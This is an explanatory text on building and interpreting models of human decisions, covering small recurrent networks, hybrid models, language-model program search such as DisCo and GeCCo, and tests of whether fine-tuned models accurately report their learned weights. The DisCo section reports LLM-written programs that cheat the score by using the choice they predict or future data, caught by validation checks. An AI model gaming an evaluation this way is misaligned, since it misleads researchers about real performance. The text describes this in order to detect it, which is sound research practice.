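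A copy may fail a test because the wording is unfamiliar rather than because it relies on a shortcut. The analyst can rephrase the question without changing the decision and see whether the copy recovers. The person should answer the altered question too, because people also skip instructions and contradict themselves. If a woman offers $10 for the unlimited coin game and $21 for the shorter one, an accurate copy should make the same offers rather than more sensible ones.

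## Turning a copy into stated rules and parameters

Turning a copy into an explanation requires stating what it has learned as rules and parameters. Researchers have tried this with networks small enough to draw, with networks that fill gaps in an existing theory, and with language models that write theories as computer programs or in plain words. They have also used a copy's predictions to find a theory's mistakes.

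Any of these methods can produce a rule that predicts choices well but is wrong about how the person makes them. A rule is more credible if the method recovers known rules from simulated choices, repeated runs find the same rule, and the rule holds in tests on the person rather than on the copy.

### Networks small enough to draw

A recurrent network is a neural network that carries some numbers, called its state, from one choice to the next. Suppose a man chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, A and B. After each round, the network computes a new state from the old state, the machine he chose and whether it paid. It uses the new state to compute the probability that he will choose A next. A large network may carry hundreds of numbers, but the networks Ji-An, Benna and Mattar fitted in *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* often carry only one to four.

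If the state is a single number, a researcher can plot the whole strategy. The state corresponds to the log odds of choosing A, ln(P(A)/P(B)), which is 0 when the man is indifferent, 1.39 when he chooses A 80 percent of the time and 2.20 at 90 percent. Suppose he is at 90 percent, chooses A, gets no payout and drops to 80 percent. That is one point on a graph, with his current preference (2.20) on the horizontal axis and the change (−0.81) on the vertical axis. If all the points for unrewarded choices of A lie on a straight line through the origin, each such choice removes 37 percent of the preference, and 0.37 is a parameter of the rule. If they lie on a curve, the percentage depends on how strong the preference already is.

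Known strategies produce recognisable shapes on this graph. A simple reinforcement learner estimates each machine's worth, so a surprising payout changes its preference a lot. A Bayesian observer instead estimates the probability that each machine is the better one. If one machine pays 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the observer is 99 percent sure that B is better, a payout from A only reduces this to 98 percent. Ji-An and colleagues compared both shapes with that of a one-unit network fitted to the choices of a monkey picking between two such options, whose payout rates swapped without warning.

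| Event | Reinforcement learner | Bayesian observer | The monkey's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen option pays nothing | Moves towards indifference | Moves towards the other option | Moves towards indifference |
| The less preferred option pays | Large change | Small change | Large change |

The monkey's strategy was therefore closer to reinforcement learning. But the graph also showed patterns missing from every classical model the researchers tried. The monkey's learning rate depended on its current preference, it tended to repeat choices only when its preference was already extreme, and payouts from one option affected it more than payouts from the other.

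When the state has two numbers, the graph becomes a map with arrows that show where each outcome moves the state. In the same task, the arrows showed that an unrewarded option's value drifted towards the value of the other option. Suppose A has a value of 0.8 and B has a value of 0.4, A gives no reward, and values move halfway in one step. An ordinary learner lowers A to 0.4, halfway to zero, while this rule lowers it only to 0.6, halfway to B's value. The researchers added the rule to a classical reinforcement-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network and better than a version in which values drift to zero. Adding the rule to the classical model produced the explanation, because the rule no longer depends on the network and anyone can test it on other choices.

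Rats and mice playing a version of the two-step task, the one with the spaceships, also moved towards having no preference when an unusual trip ended in a reward. They did this instead of repeating the choice or switching to the option that usually leads to the rewarded place, and no existing model included this tendency. Animals that showed it more strongly earned more in the task, with a correlation of 0.62.

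Across eight datasets from animals and people, the small networks predicted choices better than every classical model with the same number of state variables. The networks have far more parameters (40 to 80 for one or two units, against 2 to 10 for a classical model), but the researchers scored all the models on held-out choices, where extra parameters can worsen predictions. In simulations, the best network had as many units as the simulated strategy had state variables, and repeated fits gave consistent predictions. Fitting does not recover the individual weights, because swapping the two units along with all their connections leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers should therefore interpret the shapes on the graph rather than the weights.

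The main obstacle to studying one person this way is too little data. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices to outperform the classical models, and the human participants had made only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on every participant's choices, labelled by participant, then trained a small "student" network to match the teacher's probabilities for one participant. For one mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. The best students for people had 5 to 20 units, too many to draw on one graph, so the researchers summarised them with linear regressions.

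A student network is trained to copy a teacher network, which is itself a copy of people's choices. When a person's own choices provide little evidence, the teacher relies on what other people did, much as hierarchical fitting shrinks individual estimates toward the group. A rule found in that person's student network may therefore mostly describe the group. To check, an analyst can add the rule to a classical model, as the researchers did with the drifting value, and fit its strength to the person's own choices.

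*Cognitive model discovery via disentangled RNNs* (Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to make the state readable in a different way. In a disentangled network, every connection carries noise, and training penalises the network for each bit of information it sends. Training closes connections that don't improve prediction enough, so the researcher can list what each remaining number depends on. A high penalty also removes weak but real influences, while a low one leaves the numbers mixed together.

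### Replacing one part of a theory at a time

A hybrid model keeps the structure of an existing theory but replaces some of its equations with small neural networks. If replacing an equation improves predictions, the equation was wrong. If it doesn't, no other equation in its place would have helped much, provided there were enough data to train the network. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues applied this method to 617,871 choices by 862 people. On each trial, participants picked one of four options and won 1 to 100 points. The options' average payoffs drifted over time.

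The researchers started from the best reinforcement-learning model they could find, which had six parameters, and removed its restrictions one after another. All the models in the table predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| What the model allows | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Fixed equations with six parameters | 60.6% |
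| Any equation that updates an option's value from its old value and the new reward | 60.8% |
| Updates that also depend on the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| A memory of past rewards and choices that is separate from the values | 68.3% |
| An unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

The second row rules out a large class of proposed theories, in which people update values in a curved or uneven way. Letting the network learn any such update hardly improved predictions, and the update it learned was close to the original straight line. The problem was the assumption that a person remembers only one running value per option. Once the model had a separate memory, it predicted as well as the unrestricted network, even though it still handled rewards and past choices in separate modules and added the results.

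Eckstein and colleagues then examined the memory by feeding rewards into the fitted model and recording what changed. The model gave higher values to higher rewards without using the option's previous value, and the memory determined how sharply the model distinguished large rewards from small ones. Parts of the memory tracked the last few rewards, and others tracked the whole history. This sensitivity to rewards also predicted how long people took to respond. The model was not fitted to response times, so this prediction is evidence about the participants as well as the model.

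The open-loop runs also supported the model with a separate memory. Suppose an option pays either 40 or 80 points, then pays 60 the next time. A running average that starts at 60 and moves halfway to each new reward ends at 55 if the first reward was 40 and at 65 if it was 80, so the standard model is more likely to repeat the choice after the drop from 80. People were more likely to repeat it after the rise from 40, and so was the model with a separate memory. That model also repeated the same option about as many times in a row as people did (7.5 versus 6.9).

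The findings about memory were consistent across independent runs, and the researchers recovered them from simulated choices. However, the researchers fitted one model to everybody, and a flexible memory can also pick up differences between people, as Centaur may have done with participants' earlier choices. Further analyses indicated that this did not explain the main results, though the researchers say it may have contributed to some of them. The study therefore identifies what a theory of such choices needs to include but gives no parameters for a particular person.

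### Programs written by a language model

A computer program can serve as a theory if a reader can follow it line by line. In program search, a language model writes many such theories and improves them according to how well they predict. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and a few earlier programs with their scores, and writes a new program that turns a person's past choices and outcomes into probabilities for the next choice.
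2. An ordinary fitting routine finds the parameter values that suit each person or dataset best.
3. The new program gets a score for its predictions, often with a penalty for complexity.
4. The best programs go back into the pool of examples, and the loop starts again.

In 2025, Castro and colleagues introduced CogFunSearch, which applied this loop to human and animal choices. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure with a newer search system, AlphaEvolve, in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used 129,087 moves by 411 people who played rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. In the simplest of the programs that best predicted people's moves, the player learns the value of each move and also models the opponent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won more often than people did, and its program has a more detailed model of the opponent.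 Wang and colleagues caution that the search rewards prediction, so the programs may not match the causes of behaviour.

GeCCo, which Rmus and colleagues published in the same year, gives a language model the task description and has it write and revise models as Python functions. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026), which some of GeCCo's developers co-wrote, describes three weaknesses of such searches. The language model favours ideas that are common in its training text, programs can exploit flaws in the scoring, and two different programs may predict the same choices. Hoffman's two formulas for X + Y had this last problem in 1960. The paper suggests using brain recordings to separate such programs, since they may still imply that a person computes different values along the way.

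### DisCo's checks and scores

A program can get a good score by using the choice it is supposed to predict. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, give an example in which the program adds a bonus to the option the participant chose and only then computes the probability of that choice. Their search system, DisCo, has a component called the Validator that rejects such programs before fitting. To detect programs that use data from later trials, the Validator scrambles the data after a randomly selected trial and checks that the prediction for that trial stays the same. It also rejects programs that use the current choice, give different predictions for identical input, or count backwards from the start of the record, which in Python returns the last choice.

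Another component, the Cleaner, looks for redundant parameters. If two parameters correlate above 0.9 across participants, or if one hardly varies between participants, the language model must merge or remove the redundant parameters. The simpler program replaces the original if it scores about as well. This check is useful, but it doesn't replace parameter recovery, because two parameters can correlate when the traits really go together, and a parameter can vary widely because its estimates are noisy.

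Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on three tasks. The planning task was the two-step task. In the learning task, people chose among three options, one of which paid 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, and the best option changed every 15 rounds. In the memory task, people judged whether they had seen a word before. The researchers ran five searches from each starting point, and each search generated 200 programs with the open language model Qwen2.5-32B. They fitted a program's parameters to the first half of each person's responses and scored the program on the second half.

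The score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is twice the total log loss plus k × ln n, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of responses. A lower score is better. The table gives averages for people whose data the search had not used.

| Task | Participants | Standard model | DisCo, starting from the standard model | DisCo, starting from a nearly empty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
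| Planning | 548 | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 386 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 1,358 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

Kwon and colleagues tested what the checks contributed by switching them off in the planning task. None of the accepted programs used future outcomes, perhaps because the instructions to the language model already forbade it. But up to 17.8 percent used random draws, and up to 2.5 percent used the choice they were supposed to predict. One search without either component reached a score of 36.8. If the score covers both choices in each round, that program gave people's actual choices a typical probability of over 91 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the programs that passed the checks. Choices in this task are noisy, so a score that good is a sign of cheating or a bug.

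GeCCo had more trouble than DisCo producing valid programs. Among its candidates for the planning task, 105 used the current choice and 56 used future outcomes. In each task, only three of GeCCo's five searches ended with a valid program, while all of DisCo's did. Among valid programs, DisCo's lead in prediction depended on the scoring method. When the researchers fitted and scored programs on all of a person's responses, the two systems were level on the planning and learning tasks, and GeCCo was better on the memory task.

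### Reading the discovered programs

DisCo's gains look smaller once one reads the programs. The standard planning model in this comparison was a simplified version that left out people's tendency to repeat choices, one of their strongest habits in such tasks. The best program DisCo developed from this model lets values fade over time and adds a bias against repeating a first choice that went unrewarded. This bias is the lose-shift half of the old win-stay-lose-shift heuristic and may well be a real habit, but a fairer comparison would have included known habits in the standard model from the start.

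In the learning task, the standard model has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The best program from the nearly empty start is the same model with a single learning rate. With 45 scored choices per person, the penalty is ln 45 = 3.8 points per parameter, so dropping one parameter accounts for most of the 5.4-point improvement.

In the memory task, a program's only input is whether each word is old or new, so it can predict only two probabilities for each person, one of answering "yes" to old words and another for new words. The standard model has two parameters and can produce any such pair. DisCo's program also has two parameters and can produce any pair within the limits on their values. The 10-point difference between them therefore can't come from a better theory of memory, and those limits are a likely cause. If a participant never says "yes" to a new word in the first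 half, a model without limits predicts that they almost never will, and is heavily penalised if they do so once in the second half. DisCo's program can't predict a probability below 0.7 percent, so its penalty is smaller.

The program that DisCo developed from the standard memory model limits how far the person's threshold for saying "yes" can move, which would protect it in the same way. When the researchers fitted and scored the models on all the responses, which removed the benefit of this protection, the standard model did better than DisCo's programs, scoring 83.5 against their 89.9 (lower is better).

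A program can also pass the Validator without being sensible. In the planning task, each of the two planets has its own pair of options. The best program from the nearly empty start stores only two values for the second choice and uses them on both planets. It also uses the same two values for the planets themselves, so it treats the first option and the first planet as the same thing. Programs from this start still averaged 240.5, better than the standard model. The program is short enough for a reader to find this error in a few minutes, which is an advantage over a large network.

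Repeated searches gave only partly consistent results. Three of the five that started from the standard planning model ended with the same score, 221.83, and had probably found equivalent programs. But in two of them, people with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms had lower values of the parameter γ, and in the third they had higher values. This is probably because in some of the programs γ was the share of a value that a person keeps, and in another it was the share that fades. The language model picks the parameter names, so anyone comparing parameters across runs has to compare what they do in the code.

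There is better evidence that one parameter, the weight on planning, describes people. In all five of these searches, people with a higher weight tended to have higher IQ scores and to be younger, as earlier research would suggest. The correlations with IQ were between 0.12 and 0.19, so the weight accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in IQ.

The learning task also produced a new hypothesis. In the best program that started from the standard model, people forget the value of options they haven't chosen for a while, and they respond in the same way to good and bad surprises. The best search from that starting point scored 70.3, compared with an average of 70.6 for the simpler programs without forgetting. For one typical participant, that difference amounts to odds of roughly 1.2 to 1, so one person's choices would rarely show whether they forget. A new experiment could test this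 more directly. Kwon and colleagues point out that, if the hypothesis is right, the longer people have left an option unchosen, the longer they should take to switch to it when it becomes the best.

DisCo also looks for a single program that fits everyone and lets only the parameters differ between people. It will still assign parameter values to someone who uses a different rule, just as prospect theory assigns a probability weighting to someone who only compares worst outcomes. None of the three tasks involved gambles with stated probabilities, so it is unclear how well the method would work on such gambles.

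### Explanations in words

A language model can also explain choices in ordinary sentences. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write out reasoning about a choice between gambles and then predict what percentage of people would pick each option. They used 13,102 problems from choices13k for training and 1,462 for testing.

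For each problem, the model writes 12 answers, and each earns a reward of 1 minus the distance between its prediction and the true proportion. Suppose 71 percent of people chose option B. An answer that predicts 60 percent earns 0.89, and one that predicts 75 percent earns 0.96. If the average of the 12 rewards is 0.92, training makes the text of the second answer more likely and that of the first less likely. Answers in the right format, with the reasoning before the prediction, earn a small extra reward.

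The trained model's average squared error on new problems was 0.0148, a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The same model fine-tuned to predict without any reasoning had an error of 0.0144, and a version trained in Centaur's style had an error of 0.0155. These differences could be due to chance. The best earlier neural network had reached 0.0113. The trained model's explanations compared expected values and discussed attitudes to risk, and training made them refer more often to psychological factors and biases. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with choices by a simulated agent that maximised expected value, the explanations changed to match. This resembles a recovery test, because the researchers knew the rule behind the simulated choices.

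The reward depends only on the final prediction, not on whether the reasoning is true. If an answer mentions a fear of regret and happens to end with a good prediction, training reinforces the remark about regret too. To test whether the remark matters, a researcher could delete it and have the model finish the answer again. If the prediction stays the same, the remark probably didn't affect it. If the prediction changes, the model used the remark, but people may still choose for other reasons.

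The training data also don't show what each person chose, only the share of people who chose each option. If 71 percent chose B, it could be that 71 percent of people always choose it or that everyone chooses it 71 percent of the time, and the model's reward is the same in both cases. To explain one person's choices, the model would have to predict them from that person's own record, and someone would have to turn the model's sentences into a rule precise enough to test against those choices.

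### Using the copy to find a theory's mistakes

Centaur's developers turned a language model's explanation of people's choices into a rule of this kind, then used Centaur to correct it. In the experiment they used, people saw two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts who were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. The developers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most accurate expert. The developers wrote this as a formal model, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study.

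The developers measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the total log loss plus 2 for each parameter, so lower is better. The new rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, which meant that many of the choices the rule got wrong were predictable. To find them, the developers used scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths published in 2020. A theory's largest errors are a poor guide to improving it, because some of them occur only because people are inconsistent. The method instead looks for choices that the copy predicts well and the theory does not. If a theory gives a person's choice a probability of 30 percent and the copy gives it 90 percent, the theory is probably missing a pattern. If both give it 30 percent, the choice may have been a slip.

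In the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, people picked the product the best expert favoured over the one with more positive ratings. In one, the experts' ratings, from most to least accurate, were 1, 0, 0, 1 for product A and 0, 1, 1, 1 for product B. The rule predicts B, which has three positive ratings against two, but people picked A. The developers concluded that people don't switch strictly from counting to following the best expert. They replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two heuristics, which scored 71.7, about as good as Centaur.

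The resulting short rule matches a model with billions of parameters, and the method needed fewer than 100 participants because Centaur already existed. But the developers had revised the rule to fix errors in these same choices, so a fairer test would use new choices. The copy's shortcuts can also mislead the researcher. If Centaur predicts a choice well because a participant keeps pressing the same key, the researcher may add something about the products to the rule to explain what is only a habit. Repeating the comparison with a copy that isn't given the participant's earlier choices would show which errors remain.

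It is also hard to tell whether people combine two heuristics, because the combination can be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Following the best expert who prefers one of the products gives the same choices as adding up the ratings with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, since each weight is larger than all the later ones together. Counting positive ratings is the same as using weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1. Averaging the two sets gives weights of 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which favor A by 5.5 to 5, whereas weighting the ratings by the experts' accuracies favors B by 2.1 to 1.5.

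If the two heuristics combine in this way, the choices can show that people give the best expert more weight than his accuracy justifies, but not whether they follow two rules or add up four weighted ratings. Hiding the ratings until people click on them would give some evidence about which they do, since someone who often stops after the best expert's ratings is probably not adding up all four.

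## Asking the copy, or the person, to report the weights

When choices can't show whether people follow two rules or add up weighted ratings, an analyst can also ask them how they decided. A copy built on a language model can answer the same question about itself. In both cases the answer is about whoever gives it, unlike the theories a language model can write about other people's choices. The answer is only a claim, so the analyst has to check it against what the person or the copy chooses.

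### Checking a report against choices

Suppose a woman chooses between apartments that differ in rent, size, light and quiet. The check has four steps:

1. Estimate her weights from her choices. For each pair of apartments, take the difference on each attribute and divide it by that attribute's range, so that dollars and square metres are on the same scale. Then find the weights that make her choices most probable, using the choice rule from the first section with a weighted sum as the value of each apartment. This is called logistic regression.
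2. Ask her how heavily she weighted each attribute.
3. Correlate the reported weights with the estimated ones.
4. Put the same question to a control that lacks her particular preferences. For a person, this can be a stranger. For a copy, it can be the same model before it learned from her choices.

The control matters because most people prefer a low rent, so a stranger's guess would also correlate with her weights.

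The table shows her estimated weights and two reports she might give. Both reports list the attributes in the right order but give the wrong sizes for the weights.

| Attribute | Estimated from choices | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rent | 70 | 40 | 43 |
| Size | 15 | 30 | 21 |
| Light | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| Quiet | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Correlation with the estimates | | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Now she compares two apartments. Apartment A is cheaper by half the range of rents, and apartment B is better on each of the other attributes by 0.6 of that attribute's range. By the estimated weights, A's advantage is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35 and B's is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so she should take A. By report 1, the figures are 20 and 36, so she should take B. By report 2, they are 21.5 and 34.2, so she should also take B, even though report 2 correlates perfectly with the estimates. Moving all the weights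 closer together in proportion doesn't change the correlation, but it can change the choices. The analyst should therefore also count how many choices the reported weights predict correctly. Ranking the attributes in the right order is also weak evidence that a report is accurate, since a random ordering of four attributes is correct one time in 24.

### Models trained on hidden weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) generated the weights themselves, as in parameter recovery, and trained language models to choose by them. Each of the 100 characters they used made a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

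The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training text contained the choices but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights it was using. They also asked each model ten times per character to report its weights, in separate conversations where it could not see its earlier choices, and averaged the answers.

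| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The character's and those the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Those the model used and those it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Those the model used and those the untuned model reported | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Used and reported, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

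The untuned models are a control for common sense. Fine-tuning did not teach the random weights perfectly, so a fine-tuned model might still have preferred larger condos, as most people do, and a report based on common sense would then have been partly right. The near-zero correlations for the untuned models show that common sense contributed little. The fine-tuned models' reports therefore contained information about the new weights, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, which is not enough to replace an estimate from choices.

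To improve the reports, the researchers gave each model an example of an accurate report for each of 50 characters and tested it on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The examples did not include the weights of the characters in the test, so the models must have learned something general about reporting. Part of what they learned may have been how to use the scale, such as when to give a negative number.

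The last two rows of the table concern 100 characters who did not appear in the training on choices, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about what each would prefer, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The improvement is encouraging, because most of what we want to know about a copy was not put there by an experimenter. But without random weights, common sense can again shape both the choices and the reports. Having a different model guess the same weights would be a useful control.

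Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions of themselves, without any access to the process behind the choices. The study built on earlier work in which models fine-tuned to seek or avoid risk could report that tendency. Such a report is closer to the decisions in the earlier sections but much less detailed than a set of weights.

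### Comparing the computations behind deciding and reporting

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a report. A report is faithful if it matches the behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A man may assume that everybody cares most about rent and therefore say that he does too. If he is right about himself, his report is faithful but not grounded. The comparison of weights tests only faithfulness.

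They repeated the experiment with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, training low-rank adapters of the kind used for Centaur. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, made good decisions long before it reported its weights accurately. In a version saved early in training, the weights the model used correlated 0.82 with the characters' weights, but its reports correlated only about 0.25 with the weights it used. In a later version the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although they had not trained it on reports.

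A copy can therefore make good choices long before it can accurately report how it makes them, and some copies may never be able to. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters eventually decided about as well as the largest one, but their reports were negatively correlated with the weights they used. The researchers offer only a speculative explanation. They also found that all but the smallest model reported their weights better than chance before any training on choices, probably because the same common sense shaped their choices and reports. That may explain the correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 for new characters in the earlier study.

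Where a model stores the learned preferences seems to affect how well it can report them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers removed the adapter from more and more of them to see when the decisions changed. The preferences were five or six layers earlier in the later version than in the early version. A 40-layer model also gave better reports when training could change only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when training could change all of them. The researchers suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use preferences only if they are stored early enough.

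To test for grounding, they used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an answer. They turned an adapter up from off to full strength in small steps and estimated each part's effect on the model's answer, first for decisions and then for reports. They compared the two lists of scores by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, if three parts score 4, 1 and 0 for deciding and 3, 2 and 0 for reporting, the similarity is 0.94. If the reporting scores are instead 0, 1 and 4, it is 0.06.

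The researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. In each pair, one adapter was added to the early version of the model and the other to the later version. They kept only pairs in which both adapters led to good decisions but only the one on the later version led to accurate reports. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The most important layer for reporting was the 38th in both groups. For deciding, it was the 38th in the accurate reporters and the 49th in the others.

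Attribution scores are approximations, so the researchers also ran a direct test, switching on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of its effect on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that, in these models, accurate reports and decisions depended on some of the same learned weights.

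An analyst cannot yet use the method to tell whether a particular copy's report is grounded. Scores among the accurate reporters varied widely (standard deviation 0.26) and overlapped with those of the others. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer through an unrelated process. All the accurate reporters also used the later version, so other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the gap. Comparing 100 characters within the early version avoids that problem, but the correlation between similarity and accuracy there was only 0.20. The preferences were also simple weighted sums of five attributes.

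### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have raised the same doubt about people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people could not report what had influenced them. In one, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and changed their minds, but then said they had held the new opinion all along. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour with theories about what would plausibly cause it. Such explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but only because the theory happens to match the real cause.

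Nisbett and Wilson's own account allows for accurate reports about how rent and size affected a choice from a table of apartments, because both are noticeable and plausible reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. For example, a woman may know she gave rent the most weight without knowing that a news story about evictions made her do so.

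Around 1970, researchers tested judges' insight into their own weights more directly. They had people make a series of judgments, often more than 100, and compared the weights people stated with weights from a linear regression. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, consider the regression estimates noisy. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, criticise work from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. If someone only counts the attributes on which an option is better, a regression on the sizes of the differences misdescribes how they choose, and their accurate report may look wrong.

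In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, 239 people made 14 choices among three homes with six attributes, then stated each attribute's weight by dividing 100 percent among them. A day or two later they repeated the task with new homes. The correlation between the stated weights and those estimated from the choices, calculated across people for each attribute, averaged 0.54 in the first session and 0.53 in the second. The correlations were similar in a second study, from 0.48 to 0.51, for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners.

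These correlations look low partly because 14 choices give imprecise estimates. When the researchers simulated people who chose exactly by their stated weights, the correlations reached only 0.59 to 0.65. Real people still knew their weights imperfectly. Their stated and estimated weights predicted different choices about 14 to 17 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 7 percent for the simulated people.

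Morris and colleagues collected 100 choices per person, between homes or between films with nine attributes. They considered both a full weighted sum of the attributes and simpler heuristics, such as using a single attribute or weighting all the attributes considered equally. The full weighted sum best described only 40 percent of people. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

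These figures are not directly comparable with Cash and Oppenheimer's, because Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation across attributes for each person. As with the digital twins, someone could score well by naming what most people care about. To test for this, the researchers showed each person in a new group all the choices of one original participant, and paid them for guessing that participant's weights accurately. The correlations for these guesses averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, below the original participants' 0.80 and 0.57.

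People therefore seem to know something about their weights that an informed observer can't work out from their choices. This knowledge may come from introspection, or from memories and beliefs about themselves that the observers lacked. The result for homes also surprised experts. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict it, and they expected an average correlation of 0.44.

People were less accurate about their method than about their weights. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported which heuristics they had used, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing. Some of the apparent errors may come from the fitted models, but an analyst should trust a woman less when she says "I only looked at the rent" than when she says that rent mattered most.

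The conditions also favoured accurate reports, because people saw the attributes listed in tables and were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. People in these studies were not asked how heavily they weight a stated probability. That weight has no obvious place on a list of attributes and may be harder to report.

### When the person, the copy and the estimates disagree

Suppose an analyst trains a copy on the woman's apartment choices, estimates the weights the copy uses, and asks both the copy and the woman to report their own weights.

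| Source | Low rent | Size | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her choices | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Her report | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| The copy's choices | 45 | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| The copy's report | 45 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

The copy reports its own weights perfectly, but those weights are wrong for her. It would choose apartment B, which it scores at 33 against 22.5 for A, whereas her estimated weights favour A. The report is still useful because it shows the analyst that the copy gives rent too little weight.

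Agreement can mislead in the same way. GPT-4o's weights correlated at 0.84 with the characters' weights, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with its own weights. Given only those two figures, the correlation between its reports and the characters' weights could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.91. An analyst who wants to use a copy's report to explain the woman has to compare the report with her choices directly.

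If a person's report of her weights disagrees with the weights estimated from her choices, the estimates are not necessarily right. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, the estimated weights predicted about 93 percent of the choices used for estimation, while the stated weights predicted about 82 percent. Most of that advantage disappeared on held-out choices from the other session, where the estimated weights predicted 83 to 84 percent and the stated weights 81 to 82 percent. When an analyst has only a dozen choices, a person's report may be nearly as good a guide as the estimates, and it could serve as the prior in a Bayesian fit.

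With more time, the analyst can offer her new pairs like A and B, for which the two sets of weights predict different choices. If she keeps choosing A, her report describes her choices poorly. It may still describe how she would like to choose, for example if she thinks she worries too much about rent. Morris and colleagues asked people separately how they had chosen and how they believed one should choose, and an analyst should do the same. Calling the difference a bias still requires a normative assumption, here that her answer about how one should choose expresses what she wants.

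If the copy's report disagrees with the copy's own choices, the choices show what it will do. The analyst may be able to improve the reports without knowing the woman's true weights, by training the copy on invented characters whose weights are known, since the gains in Plunkett and colleagues' study carried over to new characters. The prompt that asks for the report should leave out the woman's past choices. Otherwise the copy can infer her weights from them, as the paid observers did, and its answer may reveal little about how the copy itself decides.

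## Deciding whether an unexplained copy can stand in for the person

Many copies can't accurately report how they decide, so users may have to judge them by their record. Psychologists faced the same problem decades before language models, when they proposed replacing expert judges with formulas fitted to the judges' own decisions. The formulas were often more accurate than the judges because they removed the judges' random errors, but they kept the judges' biases.

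### Why a formula can beat the judge it copies

In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a weighted sum to a judge's past judgments and then uses it in the judge's place. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how psychotic or neurotic 861 patients seemed, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared the formula's ratings and the psychologist's with those diagnoses.

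The formula did better than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. The gain was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses to 0.31, but it didn't require much data. Formulas fitted to about 86 patients still did better in 72 percent of the comparisons on the remaining patients.

Goldberg's explanation was that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula always gives it the same rating. The lens model, which Hammond and his colleagues put into mathematical form in 1964, shows how much this matters. In its simple form it uses three correlations:

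- the match of the weights, between the judge's formula and the best weighted sum for predicting the outcome (say 0.8)
- the predictability of the outcome, between that best weighted sum and the outcome (say 0.7)
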